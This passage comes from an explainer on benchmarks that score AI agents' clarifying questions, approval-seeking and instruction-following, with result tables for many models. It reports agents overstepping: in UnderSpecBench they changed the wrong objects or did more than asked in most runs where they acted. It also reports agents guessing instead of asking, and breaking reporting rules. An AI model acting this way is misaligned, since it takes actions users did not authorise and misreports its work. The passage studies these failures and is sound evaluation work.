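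After each turn by the new agent, the simulated developer receives a summary of the work and the changes to the code. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or ask the agent to check something external. By default it stays silent, and the agent receives only a neutral message to continue. If the real developer complained about a missing test, for example, the simulated one should complain only if the new agent also leaves the test out.

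A model judge scores the final code against a weighted list of goals, which the researchers fixed before any agent ran. A run passes if it earns at least 0.85 out of 1. A separate measure, User Correction, estimates how much steering the agent needed:

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}.$$

A correction states that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only hints at it. If the sales manager tells the agent to keep the older records (a correction) and later asks whether it is sure about the archived ones (a nudge), the total is 1.2. Requests for new work add nothing to the total. Each model attempted every task twice in the same harness.

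| Model | Runs that passed (%) | Mean judge score | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 0.801 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 0.763 | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 0.755 | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55 | 0.735 | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52 | 0.729 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 0.679 | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40 | 0.630 | 2.17 |

Wu and colleagues could extract the code from the original sessions for 93 tasks, and it passed about 78% of them. About a third of the goals it didn't meet concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which finished code can't show.

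Models that passed more often needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92 across the seven models. Part of this correlation is expected, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The amount of correction is most useful for comparing agents with similar pass rates, but in this study those agents also needed similar amounts of correction.

Wu and colleagues also found that the simulated developer conveyed 71% to 74% of the real developer's requests, depending on the model. The agents may therefore have lost marks for requirements they were never given. Since the share was similar for every model, the missing requests probably affect the absolute scores more than the ranking. The simulated developer also can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit files or look at a screen.

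### Repeatable scripts and flexible models

A simulated developer that follows recorded messages has few relevant ones to send when the new agent approaches the task differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead records the outcomes the person wanted, what would satisfy each one, and what led the person to raise or drop it. For the sales manager, one outcome would be that the older record in each pair survives, and she would raise it only if she saw the agent keep a newer one. After every turn, a language model checks the agent's work against these entries and marks each outcome as, for example, blocked, raised or dropped. It then writes the next message in the person's style.

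Jost Schatzmann and colleagues described an earlier form of this bookkeeping in 2007, called agenda-based simulation, which they used to train spoken dialogue systems. Their simulated user had a goal, such as finding a cheap bar in the centre of town and getting its phone number, and an agenda, which was a stack of things it still had to say. Each turn, it took items from the top of the stack, and the system's replies added new ones, such as a correction if the system had misheard "cheap". Rules and probabilities controlled the stack and kept the user on its goal, but the user could only communicate in coded acts like "inform: price = cheap". Simulated users built on language models can converse freely, but developers have much less control over them. SWE-WhatIf, which cites the 2007 work as an inspiration, brings back an explicit record of the user's aims and combines it with a language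 model.

Kim and colleagues compared their design with three others on 89 recorded sessions, using the same language model for all four. The goal-prompted user had only the list of outcomes. The SWE-INTERACT user had the same list and played a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. The table shows the share of replays in which a language model labelled at least one mistake of each kind.

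| Simulated user | Asked for something too early (%) | Asked for work the real user never requested (%) | Accepted or continued without steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5 | 64.0 | 1.7 |
| SWE-INTERACT | 53.4 | 70.2 | 3.4 |
| SWE-Together | 12.9 | 44.9 | 96.1 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1 | 52.2 | 5.6 |

The goal-prompted user tended to state all its wishes in its first few messages, which would ruin a test of whether the agent asks clarifying questions. The SWE-Together user rarely spoke too early but was passive in nearly every replay, usually because none of its recorded messages fitted the conversation. Some of that passivity may have been appropriate, since this user is designed to stay silent when the agent needs no help.

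To test whether these differences affect scores, Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of the same agent. One repeated the actions that the real developer had objected to, and the other avoided them. The careful version should score better because it gives the user less to complain about. With the SWE-WhatIf user, it won 66.3% of the comparisons. With the other three designs, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, statistically indistinguishable from chance. An evaluation with one of those users could therefore miss a real difference in how well two agents collaborate. SWE-WhatIf did best, but Kim and colleagues created it, and its user still requested extra work in more than half of the replays.

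A simpler mixture of stored facts and a language model may be enough to test clarifying questions alone. The builder can store the facts, have the model pick the one that answers the agent's question, and return the stored wording. The model then can't invent a definition of a duplicate, although it can still pick a fact when the question was too vague to deserve one. This setup isn't enough to test whether the agent adapts to corrections, because the simulated manager has to notice that the agent is keeping the wrong records before she can object.

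## Scoring clarifying questions

Suppose four agents each work on a copy of the customer database, with a simulated manager who will define a duplicate if asked. The first agent deletes records without asking anything. The second asks whether there is anything else it should know, which doesn't tell the manager what information the agent needs. The third asks what counts as a duplicate, but its copy contains no records that the two definitions would treat differently. The fourth asks the same question after deleting the records.

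Counting questions would identify only an agent that never asked any. To detect the other faults, a scorer has to record whether the agent noticed the missing information, whether it asked about that information, whether the answer could change the result, and when the agent asked.

### Noticing the gap

The simplest score treats noticing a missing detail as a yes-or-no decision. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) altered two benchmarks, set in an online shop and a simulated household respectively, so that half of the tasks lacked a detail the agent needed. Recall is the share of these incomplete tasks in which the agent asked for clarification. Precision is the share of incomplete tasks among all those in which it asked. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either one is low.

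If half the tasks are missing information, an agent that asks in every task would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. That F1 looks decent even though the agent never judges whether it needs to ask. Evaluators should therefore also report how often the agent asks when nothing is missing. This rate separated Llama 3.1 70B from Claude Sonnet 4 in Ambig-SWE.

Matsnev had agents give separate numbers at each step for their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. An agent may hesitate because the shop sells many similar shirts or because the user never gave a size, but only the missing size calls for a question. On the household tasks, using separate numbers raised F1 by an average of 73% across five models, compared with a single confidence score.

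An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed that information was missing. *iPrefBench*, the benchmark for phone agents, reports failed runs in which the agent noticed and others in which it didn't. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning and then settled on a guess. In another case, an agent booking a round trip accepted the dates that the app had filled in, without treating them as something for the user to decide. A reminder to ask might help with the guessing, but probably not with a choice that the agent never recognised.

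Other agents guess correctly without asking, and *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores these cases separately. A simulated user presents a flawed problem in computational science, such as a fluid-flow simulation with a missing boundary condition, and the model has to produce a complete specification. A model judge decides whether the specification is correct and faithful to the user's intention, and separately whether the model clarified every gap with the user. A correct specification counts as a grounded resolution if the model asked and as a silent resolution if it didn't. The agent that guessed email addresses and happened to be right would count as a silent resolution.

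### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

Most real tasks have more than one gap, so a scorer also needs to know which gaps the agent's questions addressed. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tracks this for 300 tasks, half from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. Human annotators added three to five gaps to each task, 1,131 altogether.

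About 42% of the gaps are missing information, such as how many seconds make a racing driver's pit stop "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a query about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. The annotators rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as port 8080. Reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

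Many of the gaps only become apparent during the work. Given the database requests and a way to ask questions, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps without access to the databases and 61% with access. An evaluation that lets agents ask questions only at the start would therefore miss most of the useful ones.

Agents ask questions through ask_human, a tool that returns stored answers. Llama 3.3 70B matches each question to the list of gaps. According to human labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. The researchers added more example phrasings to tasks where it rejected too many good questions.

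Their main measure is Ask-F1. Let $Q$ be the questions the agent asked, $Q_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant ones, $B$ the gaps in the task and $B_{\text{addr}}$ the gaps that the agent's questions resolved. Then

$$P = \frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|}, \qquad R = \frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions are relevant, and they resolve four gaps. The agent's recall is 80% and its precision 8%, so its Ask-F1 is $2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80 / 0.88$, or 14.5%. Another agent asks three questions, all relevant, and resolves three of the five gaps. Its precision is 100%, its recall 60% and its Ask-F1 75%.

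The table shows how four models did when given all the information and when given ask_human instead. A model passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three tries. All figures are percentages.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
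| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

The GPT models left gaps unresolved because they asked too few questions. They asked between 1.0 and 1.8 per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. On the database tasks, Gemini asked many questions that resolved nothing. It averaged 6.6 questions per task, and only about a third were relevant.

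The pass rates fall so steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, will resolve all four in about 14% of its runs, and in at least one of three runs about 36% of the time. The 36% figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39% on the database tasks. An agent can therefore be fairly good at asking and still fail most of the benchmark.

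The paper's leaderboard also includes newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and its recall on those tasks doubled to 55%. It passed 27% of the database tasks, with an Ask-F1 of 59%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15% of the software tasks and 39% of the database tasks. Even the improved models left close to half or more of the software gaps unresolved.

Trinh and colleagues also used their measure to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. They rewarded it for each relevant question, gave a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Both its Ask-F1 and its pass rate improved. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, which suggests that a model can learn a general habit of asking when it needs to.

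### What Ask-F1 leaves out

A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean a better chance of finishing the task. In the earlier example with five gaps, an agent might ask ten questions, five of which are relevant and resolve all five gaps. Its recall would be 100%, its precision 50% and its Ask-F1 67%. The agent that resolved only three gaps has a higher Ask-F1, 75%, even though it lacks information it needs to complete the task and the other agent doesn't. Similarly, on the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest pass rate.

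Recall also counts all gaps equally. If the sales manager's request omits both the definition of a duplicate and the report's title, asking about either raises recall by the same amount, even though a wrong title takes seconds to fix and a wrong definition can destroy customer records.

The measure also doesn't account for the user's time. A question the manager can answer in one word counts against the agent as much as one she has to take to the legal department. Combining questions to save her time even lowers the agent's score, because a message that asks about several gaps can match only one of them. Asking five questions in separate messages would earn full recall, but listing them in one message would earn a fifth of that, even though many users would prefer the list.

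The formula may penalize repeated questions too little. It counts a relevant question as relevant each time the agent asks it, so an agent that repeated one good question ten times would keep a precision of 100%. iPrefBench corrects both problems. A model judge splits each message into individual requests, and precision is the number of distinct details obtained divided by the number of requests. A message with three useful questions counts as three requests, and repeats lower the score.

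Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent refrains from asking questions when nothing is missing. Evaluators who use Ask-F1 should add complete tasks as controls and report recall, precision, the number of interruptions and the pass rate alongside the Ask-F1 score.

### Whether the answer could change the result

To weight gaps by importance, LHAW had a language model score how much each one matters. *From Questions to Decisions*, by Tang, Fan and colleagues, computes importance instead. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, published in November 2026, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, while a person or a simulated operator has the missing facts, such as that a van must be back by 10:00. An optimisation solver, software that finds the best plan under a set of rules,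 can calculate how much each fact matters.

Let $\ell(x;\theta)$ be the loss of a plan $x$ in a problem $\theta$. The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. For any other plan, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that hasn't learned a fact $h$ doesn't know whether it faces the problem $\theta$ without the fact or the problem $\theta_h$ with it. The value of the fact is

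$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}.$$

The agent chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, and $\Delta_h$ is that loss. Suppose the cheapest delivery plan costs $100 but fails if the van has to be back by 10:00, and the best plan that works either way costs $135. The cheap plan has a worst-case loss of 1. The safe plan costs 35% more than necessary if there is no deadline, so its worst-case loss is 0.35, and $\Delta_h$ is 0.35. If one plan is best whether or not the deadline exists, $\Delta_h$ is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking.

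A fact can sound important, and even affect the outcome, without affecting the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the fact has no value. The true price of maltose changes the best blend and has a value of 0.093. The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In one transport task, a 25-minute limit on rides has no value to an agent that knows only the records, but a value of 0.141 to one that knows all the other facts. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate the value under both conditions and count a fact as relevant if either value is above zero.

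Many of the relevant facts have a twin, a similar fact about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. For instance, the return time of one van may be relevant, and the return time of another van may be its twin. An agent that asks at random should learn relevant facts and twins equally often. The table shows what four models learned before submitting their first plan and how good their plans were.

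| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned (%) | Twins learned (%) | Loss of first plan | Loss of final plan | Loss with all facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52 | 41 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43 | 38 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

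The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they preferred the relevant facts only slightly. On 17 larger tasks the preference disappeared, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task. Between 58% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 98% (GLM-5.3 Flash) of the first plans were unworkable, compared with 5% to 28% of plans when the models had all the facts from the start.

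An evaluator should score an agent's clarifying questions before the agent gets any feedback, because feedback can partly make up for not asking. The operator could reject a plan, and the agent could then revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections, because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. The other three models' losses were far apart before feedback and almost equal on the final plans.

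The twins are a strict control because the solver calculates a fact's value from its true content, which the agent doesn't know when it decides whether to ask. The second van's actual return time doesn't change the plan, but a much earlier one might have, so asking about it could have been sensible. Even a perfect agent might therefore ask about some twins. The operator also answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent learns nothing by asking whether anything has changed since the last update, even though that would be a good question for a real dispatcher.

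Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. The participants had the missing facts in writing and could see whether a plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the replies from an ordinary simulated operator. People often just said that the plan was wrong. A simulated user that explains every mistake makes it easier for an agent to succeed without asking questions. The researchers therefore used the human sessions to build another simulated operator, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. They used this operator for the results in the table.

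### When the agent asked

Ask-F1 also gives the same credit for a question before the first deletion as for one after the last. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how much timing matters, using 84 underspecified tasks from LHAW. It removed the agents' ability to ask and instead inserted the missing information as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with the complete request. The information arrived whether or not the agent had noticed the gap, so the comparison separates the effect of timing from the ability to ask.

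The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three tries, for tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas and repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Benchmark | Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
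| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On the tool-use tasks, supplying the missing goal 10% of the way through the run restored nearly all of the lost success, but supplying it at 30% restored only about a quarter. On the repair tasks, the answer still helped a good deal 90% of the way through, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can redo a chain of tool calls.

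Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the general claim in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Late information about inputs did lower success on MCP-Atlas, from 33% to 25%, but that is a difference of only about two of the 28 combinations of model and task. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, inputs and constraints was always better than none.

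In a further 300 sessions on office tasks from TheAgentCompany, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late about goals. They may be right, but in their own experiment on this benchmark, supplying a missing goal made no reliable difference at any point, probably because agents solved so few tasks even with complete requests. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in fewer, 3% against 11%.

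For tasks that involve irreversible actions, it is better to check whether the agent asked its question before the first action that depended on the answer than to measure how far into the run it asked. An agent might spend the first half of its run reading the customer database and ask about duplicates just before the first merge. The delay does no harm because the agent has not yet merged any records.

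### What happens when agents are told to ask

Tasks in iPrefBench contain on average 0.89 details that only the user can supply, but the seven agents sent the user only 0.08 to 0.35 messages per task. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, obtained 44% of these details. The obvious remedy for under-asking is to tell agents to ask more.

The researchers then added a phase in which the agent, before starting work, had to look for ambiguities it couldn't resolve from the user's history and ask about them.

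| Model | Instructions | Tasks solved (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Messages to user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Ask when needed | 39.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Added question phase | 53.8 | 85.0 | 42.5 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ask when needed | 26.2 | 21.2 | 70.6 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Added question phase | 35.4 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 0.84 |

Both models solved more tasks but asked more unnecessary questions. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much of the user's time the questions take. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose by 14.6 percentage points, with about 1.1 extra messages per task. If a failed task takes 20 minutes of the user's time, the improvement saves her about three minutes per task on average, so the extra questions save time overall if she can answer each message in less than about two and a half minutes. Most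 questions about a restaurant booking would take much less time than that to answer.

A model can also have high precision while asking too few questions. With more of the user's history, Qwen3.8-27B asked fewer unnecessary questions and its precision rose. But its recall of details that only the user could supply fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, so it had also stopped asking some necessary questions.

### Finding the right person to ask

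So far the agent has had one user who knows everything it needs. In a company, that knowledge may be split between people. The sales manager may know what counts as a duplicate, while someone in finance knows which records the auditors need. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from TokenWave AI, tests this with 101 software projects in a simulated firm with 26 colleagues. The requirements for a typical task are spread among six of them, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German news report on the benchmark (Cornelißen, 2026). The agent has eight hours to collect the requirements, resolve contradictions, and write and test the code.

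Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleagues responsible for the relevant work, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a related benchmark, notes that SWE-CoWork's colleagues answer questions that supply enough context, so some messages may also have reached the right person but been too vague to get an answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages in the average task and learned about 2% of the requirements.

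A scorer for this kind of work should therefore record whom the agent asked and whether it followed up on unanswered questions, neither of which Ask-F1 covers. It should also include a control in which the agent has complete information. When given the full specification, GPT-6 Astra passed 79% of tests, up from 63%, but still completed only 8 of the 101 tasks, so better questions alone would not have helped it finish more.

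### Asking for permission

An agent may know exactly what the user wants and still need to ask before doing it. For example, the sales manager may have fully defined what counts as a duplicate, but if the agent finds that her rule would delete 40,000 customers, she would surely want to know that first.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases among its 516 tasks across nine everyday apps, such as shopping and music. Of these, 306 require one kind of conversation with the user: clarifying an ambiguity, reporting that something is impossible, or getting approval. The other 210 combine two or three kinds. To create an approval task, the researchers take a task an agent can complete alone and raise the stakes, for example by sharply increasing the price of an item. The simulated user has a stored decision, and code checks both the final state and whether the agent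 asked for that decision.

Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of approval task, which a scorer should keep separate. In one, the user has told the agent to check back if the price has gone up, so the agent only has to obey. In the other, the agent has to recognise for itself that the stakes are higher. A good score on tasks with an explicit rule is weak evidence of how the agent would behave without one.

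Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall result, solving 48.6% of the tasks. It solved 35.7% of those that combined several kinds of conversation. GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% of all the tasks, but it solved 78.1% when it had the user's knowledge from the start, so much of the difficulty was in communicating with the user. These figures cover all three kinds of conversation, so they don't show how well the models asked for approval.

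*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when it would be wise to seek approval but nothing forces them to. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task in running software systems, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each task comes in 32 wordings that vary how clearly the user states the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. The environment and the correct action stay the same across wordings. Code then checks whether the agent overstepped, meaning that it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

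The agents ran in a mode that let them act without confirmation. The table shows percentages of all runs.

| Harness | Model | Correct action and nothing more | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode | Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Codex | Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
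| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. It had the highest success rate but also overstepped most often, so scoring only completed tasks would rank the most reckless agent first. When the agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

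The agents asked more often when targets were vague, but higher stakes hardly changed their behavior. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread. Under the rule that an agent should ask when the expected loss $pL$ from acting exceeds the loss $c$ from asking, a larger $L$ should have made them ask noticeably more often. A builder can test for this by giving an agent the same vague requests in two settings, one where it can undo the action and one where it can't, and comparing how often it asks.

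## Scoring how precisely an agent follows instructions

Once the agent knows what the sales manager means by a duplicate, it still has to follow her rules. Suppose she tells it to back up the table before deleting anything, leave archived records alone, keep the report under 200 words, and list every record it couldn't match. Evaluators split this instruction into separate constraints and mark each one pass, fail or not applicable, because a single score would not show which rule the agent broke.

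| Constraint | Evidence | Checked by | Not applicable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the table before the first deletion | Order of the agent's commands | Code | The agent deletes nothing |
| Leave archived records alone | Every write to the database during the run | Code | The table has no archived records |
| Keep the report under 200 words | The report | Code | There is no report |
| List every record it couldn't match | The report, compared with the trajectory | Model judge | The agent matched every record |

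*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calculates the share of rules that an agent obeyed. It leaves out rules that never came into play, because they provide no evidence of obedience. It also avoids counting one mistake several times. If a missing file makes five rules fail at once, it keeps the most serious failure and marks the other four as not applicable.

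An agent that deletes nothing can't break the backup rule, so an evaluator should report how many rules applied to each agent and whether it finished the job.

Code can do many of these checks if the harness logs every action. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check which files an agent changed, how many lines it changed, whether it ran a particular command with the required options, and whether it acted in the required order. Code can confirm that an agent ran tests but not that the tests were adequate, so a model judge decides that. In Harness-IF, code alone decided only 13% of the verdicts, so the results depend heavily on the judge's reliability.

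### From IFEval to agents

This kind of scoring became standard in 2023 with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts for language models by Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues. Each prompt asks for a piece of text and adds rules that code can check, such as a minimum number of words. The rules apply only to the model's single reply.

An agent's instructions cover how it works as well as what it produces, and they apply for the whole job. They can come from several sources: the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model; a project file such as CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads for every job in that project; the descriptions of the agent's tools; and the user. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted the rules from all these sources in 217 coding tasks and arrived at an average of 33 checks per task.

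### Strict scoring

With a list of verdicts, an evaluator can report the share of constraints the agent met, or the share of runs in which it met all of them. The two can be far apart. If an agent meets each of $n$ constraints with probability $p$, and the constraints are independent, it meets them all with probability $p^n$. For ten constraints that it meets 95% of the time,

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

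so four runs in ten break at least one rule. With thirty constraints, the agent would meet them all in only 21% of runs. The strict figure is the relevant one for a user who needs every rule obeyed. But because it depends so much on the length of the list, strict scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

ANCHOR, from October 2026, reports both figures for 358 coding tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests from 23 software projects. A language model wrote constraints for each task, choosing from 78 types that the researchers had found in developers' messages to coding agents. A typical instruction requires the agent to limit its changes to one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a new test before reporting that it has finished. The tasks contain 2,836 individual constraints, about eight per task.

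They also contain 600 relations between constraints. AND means the agent must meet several constraints together. THEN means it must also meet them in a given order. PRIORITY means two constraints conflict and the instruction specifies which one takes precedence.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models in two harnesses, OpenCode and Cline, and a tenth, Claude Opus 4.8, only in Cline. The table shows results for nine of the 19 model-harness combinations, with all figures as percentages.

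| Harness | Model | Tasks completed without constraints | Tasks completed with constraints | Single constraints met | Relations met | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3 | 43.6 | 70.1 | 63.7 | 19.0 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex | 35.5 | 37.4 | 68.9 | 63.4 | 12.3 |
| Cline | GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.9 | 37.7 | 64.1 | 57.5 | 9.2 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 36.3 | 67.4 | 62.6 | 11.5 |
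| Cline | GPT-5.4 | 33.5 | 36.9 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.4-Mini | 31.2 | 30.6 | 60.1 | 51.1 | 7.3 |
| Cline | GPT-5.4-Mini | 23.1 | 22.3 | 32.4 | 23.5 | 4.1 |
| OpenCode | Qwen-3.5-Flash | 21.5 | 18.7 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 1.0 |
| Cline | Qwen-3.5-Flash | 24.9 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 39.2 | 2.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting 70.1% of individual constraints and passing every check on 19.0% of tasks. If each task had eight constraints and failures were independent, that rate would produce a full pass on only about 6% of tasks. The observed 19.0% is higher because failures cluster in some tasks and some tasks have few constraints.

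Since it completed 43.6% of the tasks, it must have completed at least 24.6% while breaking some rule. A benchmark that only ran the project's tests would count all of those as successes.

An agent can also obey every rule and still fail the task. In OpenCode, GLM-5.1 passed every check on 7.4% of the tasks it failed and on only 3.9% of those it completed. An agent that changes very little obeys many prohibitions by default. The most useful figure is probably the share of all tasks that an agent completes while passing every check. ANCHOR doesn't report this share directly, but readers can calculate it for most configurations from the published numbers. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode completed 36.3% of the tasks and passed every check on 13.8% of those, so it did both on about 5% of all tasks.

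The harness had a large effect on some models. GPT-5.4-Mini met almost twice as many single constraints in OpenCode as in Cline, while Qwen-3.5-Flash did much better in Cline.

### Which rules agents break

Rules on reporting, such as listing the changed files and the test results, were the hardest in ANCHOR. The agents followed 41.0% of them, compared with 50.1% of rules on workflow and 56.6% of rules on testing. They followed 66.6% of the limits on what they could change and 72.4% of the rules on outside software packages. Many rules in the last two categories are prohibitions, which a cautious agent can obey by not acting.

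Agents had more trouble following instructions in order than handling conflicts between them. They satisfied 46.7% of THEN relations, 58.1% of AND relations and 64.0% of PRIORITY relations. The true figure for THEN may be lower, because the model judge sometimes passed runs in which the agent did the right things in the wrong order.

The strict score is unfair when a task has a PRIORITY relation. Suppose the manager says to finish by noon, but to check every merge by hand even if that makes the agent late. An agent that checks every merge and finishes at one o'clock has done what she asked. It passes the relation but fails the noon deadline, which is also scored on its own, so ANCHOR counts the whole task as a failure. A builder can avoid this by marking the overruled constraint as not applicable.

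### Whether the rules themselves are fair

When a language model writes the constraints, some may be impossible to follow. One might limit changes to a single folder when the bug is in another. Zhu and colleagues had five senior engineers independently judge every constraint in 50 of the tasks. The engineers found 94% of the constraints feasible, 94% consistent with the project (no invented file names, for example) and 96% realistic, meaning that a senior engineer might plausibly ask for them.

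These rates are good for single constraints, but strict scoring requires an agent to pass every check, so a few infeasible constraints can affect many tasks. If the infeasible 6% were scattered at random, a task with eight constraints would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one. No agent could both finish such a task and pass every check. The engineers' audit therefore suggests that the highest possible strict score is well below 100%, though infeasible constraints alone can't account for the best agent's score of only 19.0%.

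Zhu and colleagues also ran the tasks without the constraints to see whether the constraints made the work harder. Across the seven models in their main comparison, each run in both harnesses, adding constraints raised the completion rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with individual changes ranging from −4.1 to +4.5 points. The constraints evidently didn't stop agents from completing tasks. This is weaker evidence that an agent could have obeyed all of them, because an agent can complete a task by ignoring a constraint that gets in the way.

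### Rules the agent would have followed anyway

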